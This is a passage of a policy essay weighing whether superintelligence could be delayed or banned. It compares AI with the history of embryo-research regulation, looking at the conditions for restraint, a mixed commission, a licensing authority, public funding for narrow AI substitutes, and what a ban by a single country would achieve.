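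Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, wants to slow research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Its researchers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but cannot prevent it. The delay would allow fourteen years, slightly more than Britain needed for embryos. But agreeing on it would require most of the cooperation that the extra time is supposed to make possible.

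### How AI scores on the conditions for restraint

The table applies the conditions discussed earlier for lasting restraint to AI as it stood in late 2026. The ratings are rough.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell what the rule forbids | Partly | Computing power is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, and the British and American bills define superintelligence differently |
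| Little commercial value | No | Companies sell each new model on the way |
| No race between states | No | Trump refuses to slow down, and the United States still restricts chip sales to China |
| A substitute exists | Partly | Narrow systems do some scientific work very well, but none replaces a general assistant |
| Others can detect a breach | Partly | Large data centres are hard to hide, but the research done inside them is not |
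| Experts agree that nobody could contain the harm | No | Many researchers fear this, while most AI companies expect to keep control |
| The field is small and its pioneers will stop | No | Hinton and Bengio urge caution, but thousands of others can do the work |

None of the six earlier cases combined as much commercial value and military interest as advanced AI does. Biological weapons come closest in military interest, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on them. If the conditions are any guide, a ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep than any limit on embryo research.

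Matthan slightly overstates his case when he says that AI fails every one of his conditions. Some pioneers have been persuaded, and some leaders of the field would stop on certain terms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. He gives up little by making this offer while nobody accepts it, but an agreement could build on this kind of commitment.

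### What governments could borrow without a ban

**A mixed commission**

Warnock had no connection to IVF or embryology. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Mary Warnock at 100*, the historian Duncan Wilson argues that this helped her, because the government of the day thought outsiders were best placed to scrutinise the professions. A House of Lords committee recommended her approach for AI in 2018, and Clement-Jones complained that nobody had followed it.

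Britain has since set up a narrower commission, on AI in healthcare, which published its recommendations in September 2026. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research, welcomed them and says it worked closely with the commission (HRA, 2026). The members listed in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* include a legal scholar who has written widely on AI and the chief medical informatics officer of an American hospital group. They are well qualified to say how a hospital should use AI, but a commission on whether anyone should build superintelligence would also need members who have not made a career in AI.

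Such a commission would struggle to get independent advice. Anne McLaren could teach Warnock's committee embryology, and much of the science was in published journals. But the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that make them, and those companies keep much of the evidence secret. A commission could ask for legal power to see it, a power Warnock's committee never needed.

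The best argument for a standing licensing authority is that Parliament cannot foresee every technique. *The regulation of scientific developments* (HFEA, 2022) reports that in 2015 the HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to use CRISPR on human embryos in research, under an Act that predates CRISPR. An AI authority with similar discretion could assess a new training method without waiting for a new law.

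British officials currently test advanced models only with the companies' consent. Tarassenko wanted the government to consider making the tests compulsory. Acemoglu similarly says that the AI safety institutes and European bodies lack the authority to influence the industry. Even with legal powers, an AI authority would have to judge new models every few weeks and compete for staff with companies that pay far more, whereas the fertility regulator oversees a few research projects whose methods change slowly. The cost of getting a licence could also protect the largest companies from smaller rivals.

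Governments could set a limit early, by forbidding something that no company can yet do and nobody yet earns money from. Companies would have less reason to fight such a rule than one that closed an existing business. However, outsiders cannot always tell what a company can already do, so a legislature might set a limit it believed was distant and then find that an unreleased model had already passed it.

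**Public money for substitutes.** Induced pluripotent stem cells made the embryo dispute less heated by giving scientists most of what they wanted without using embryos. Narrower AI might ease the dispute over superintelligence in the same way. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already outperforms every human at its one task, as Tarassenko pointed out, but it cannot run a company or command an army.

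A good substitute would make waiting much cheaper. The earlier break-even calculation supposed that a technology would save 10 million lives a year and might kill all 8 billion people. If narrower AI could save 8 million of those lives anyway, a year without superintelligence would cost 2 million. The delay would then need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only

2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00025, or 0.025 percentage points,

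which is a fifth of the original figure.

Public money can influence which kind of AI arrives first. Maas suggests that early funding for other methods, and hardware suited to them, may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, by decades. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent more on practical computing. Lloyd told the Lords that a British-backed fund was distributing £15 million for research on keeping AI under control, while a separate government unit was investing over £500 million in British AI companies. Moving a tenth of that investment to the research fund would more than quadruple the fund. The same money could instead pay for narrow scientific tools.

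The comparison with stem cells is weakest on whether people want the thing they would be giving up. Stem-cell scientists did not need the embryo itself, but AI companies and many of their customers want generality, because one system that can do most jobs is worth more than a hundred tools that each do one. Narrow tools also need skilled people to choose the problems and connect the results.

British embryo law sets no date for reviewing the 14-day limit, and people now argue about whether changing it would break a promise. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics said the law had lasted because of Warnock's ethical foundations, but it urged the government to update the law now because research is reaching its limits. An AI law would need updating much sooner, so it should state from the start who can change the limit and on what evidence.

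A review date would also let companies prepare for a ban to end. If they expected it to end in two years, they could keep their chips and research teams ready and start racing the day it lapsed. A law could reduce the incentive to prepare by keeping the ban in place unless an independent body found that the conditions for lifting it had been met, but companies would then put their effort into influencing that body.

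### If one country acts alone

If Britain banned superintelligence without an agreement abroad, the ban would most resemble Germany's embryo law, which forbids at home what foreign laboratories continue to do. British developers would have to stop or leave, and British businesses would probably go on buying AI from American and Chinese companies, much as German scientists import stem cells. Germany limits stem-cell imports with a cut-off date, but Britain has no easy equivalent for AI. It could refuse to buy from any company trying to build superintelligence, but this would exclude most of the best models and hurt Britain more than the companies.

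One aim of Germany's law was to keep Germans from taking part in a wrong, and the law could achieve that whatever other countries did. A country that bans superintelligence for fear of extinction gains almost nothing from its own restraint if somebody else builds it. It might still set an example, as Hunt hopes Britain will. Many countries did adopt a 14-day rule for embryo research, but they did so when the rule didn't restrict their scientists' work.

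The United States could achieve more by itself because its companies are ahead. If Trump is right that their lead over China is at least a year, an American ban might delay superintelligence by about that long, and perhaps longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American work. Any gain in safety would depend on how American researchers used the time and how careful Chinese developers were when they caught up.
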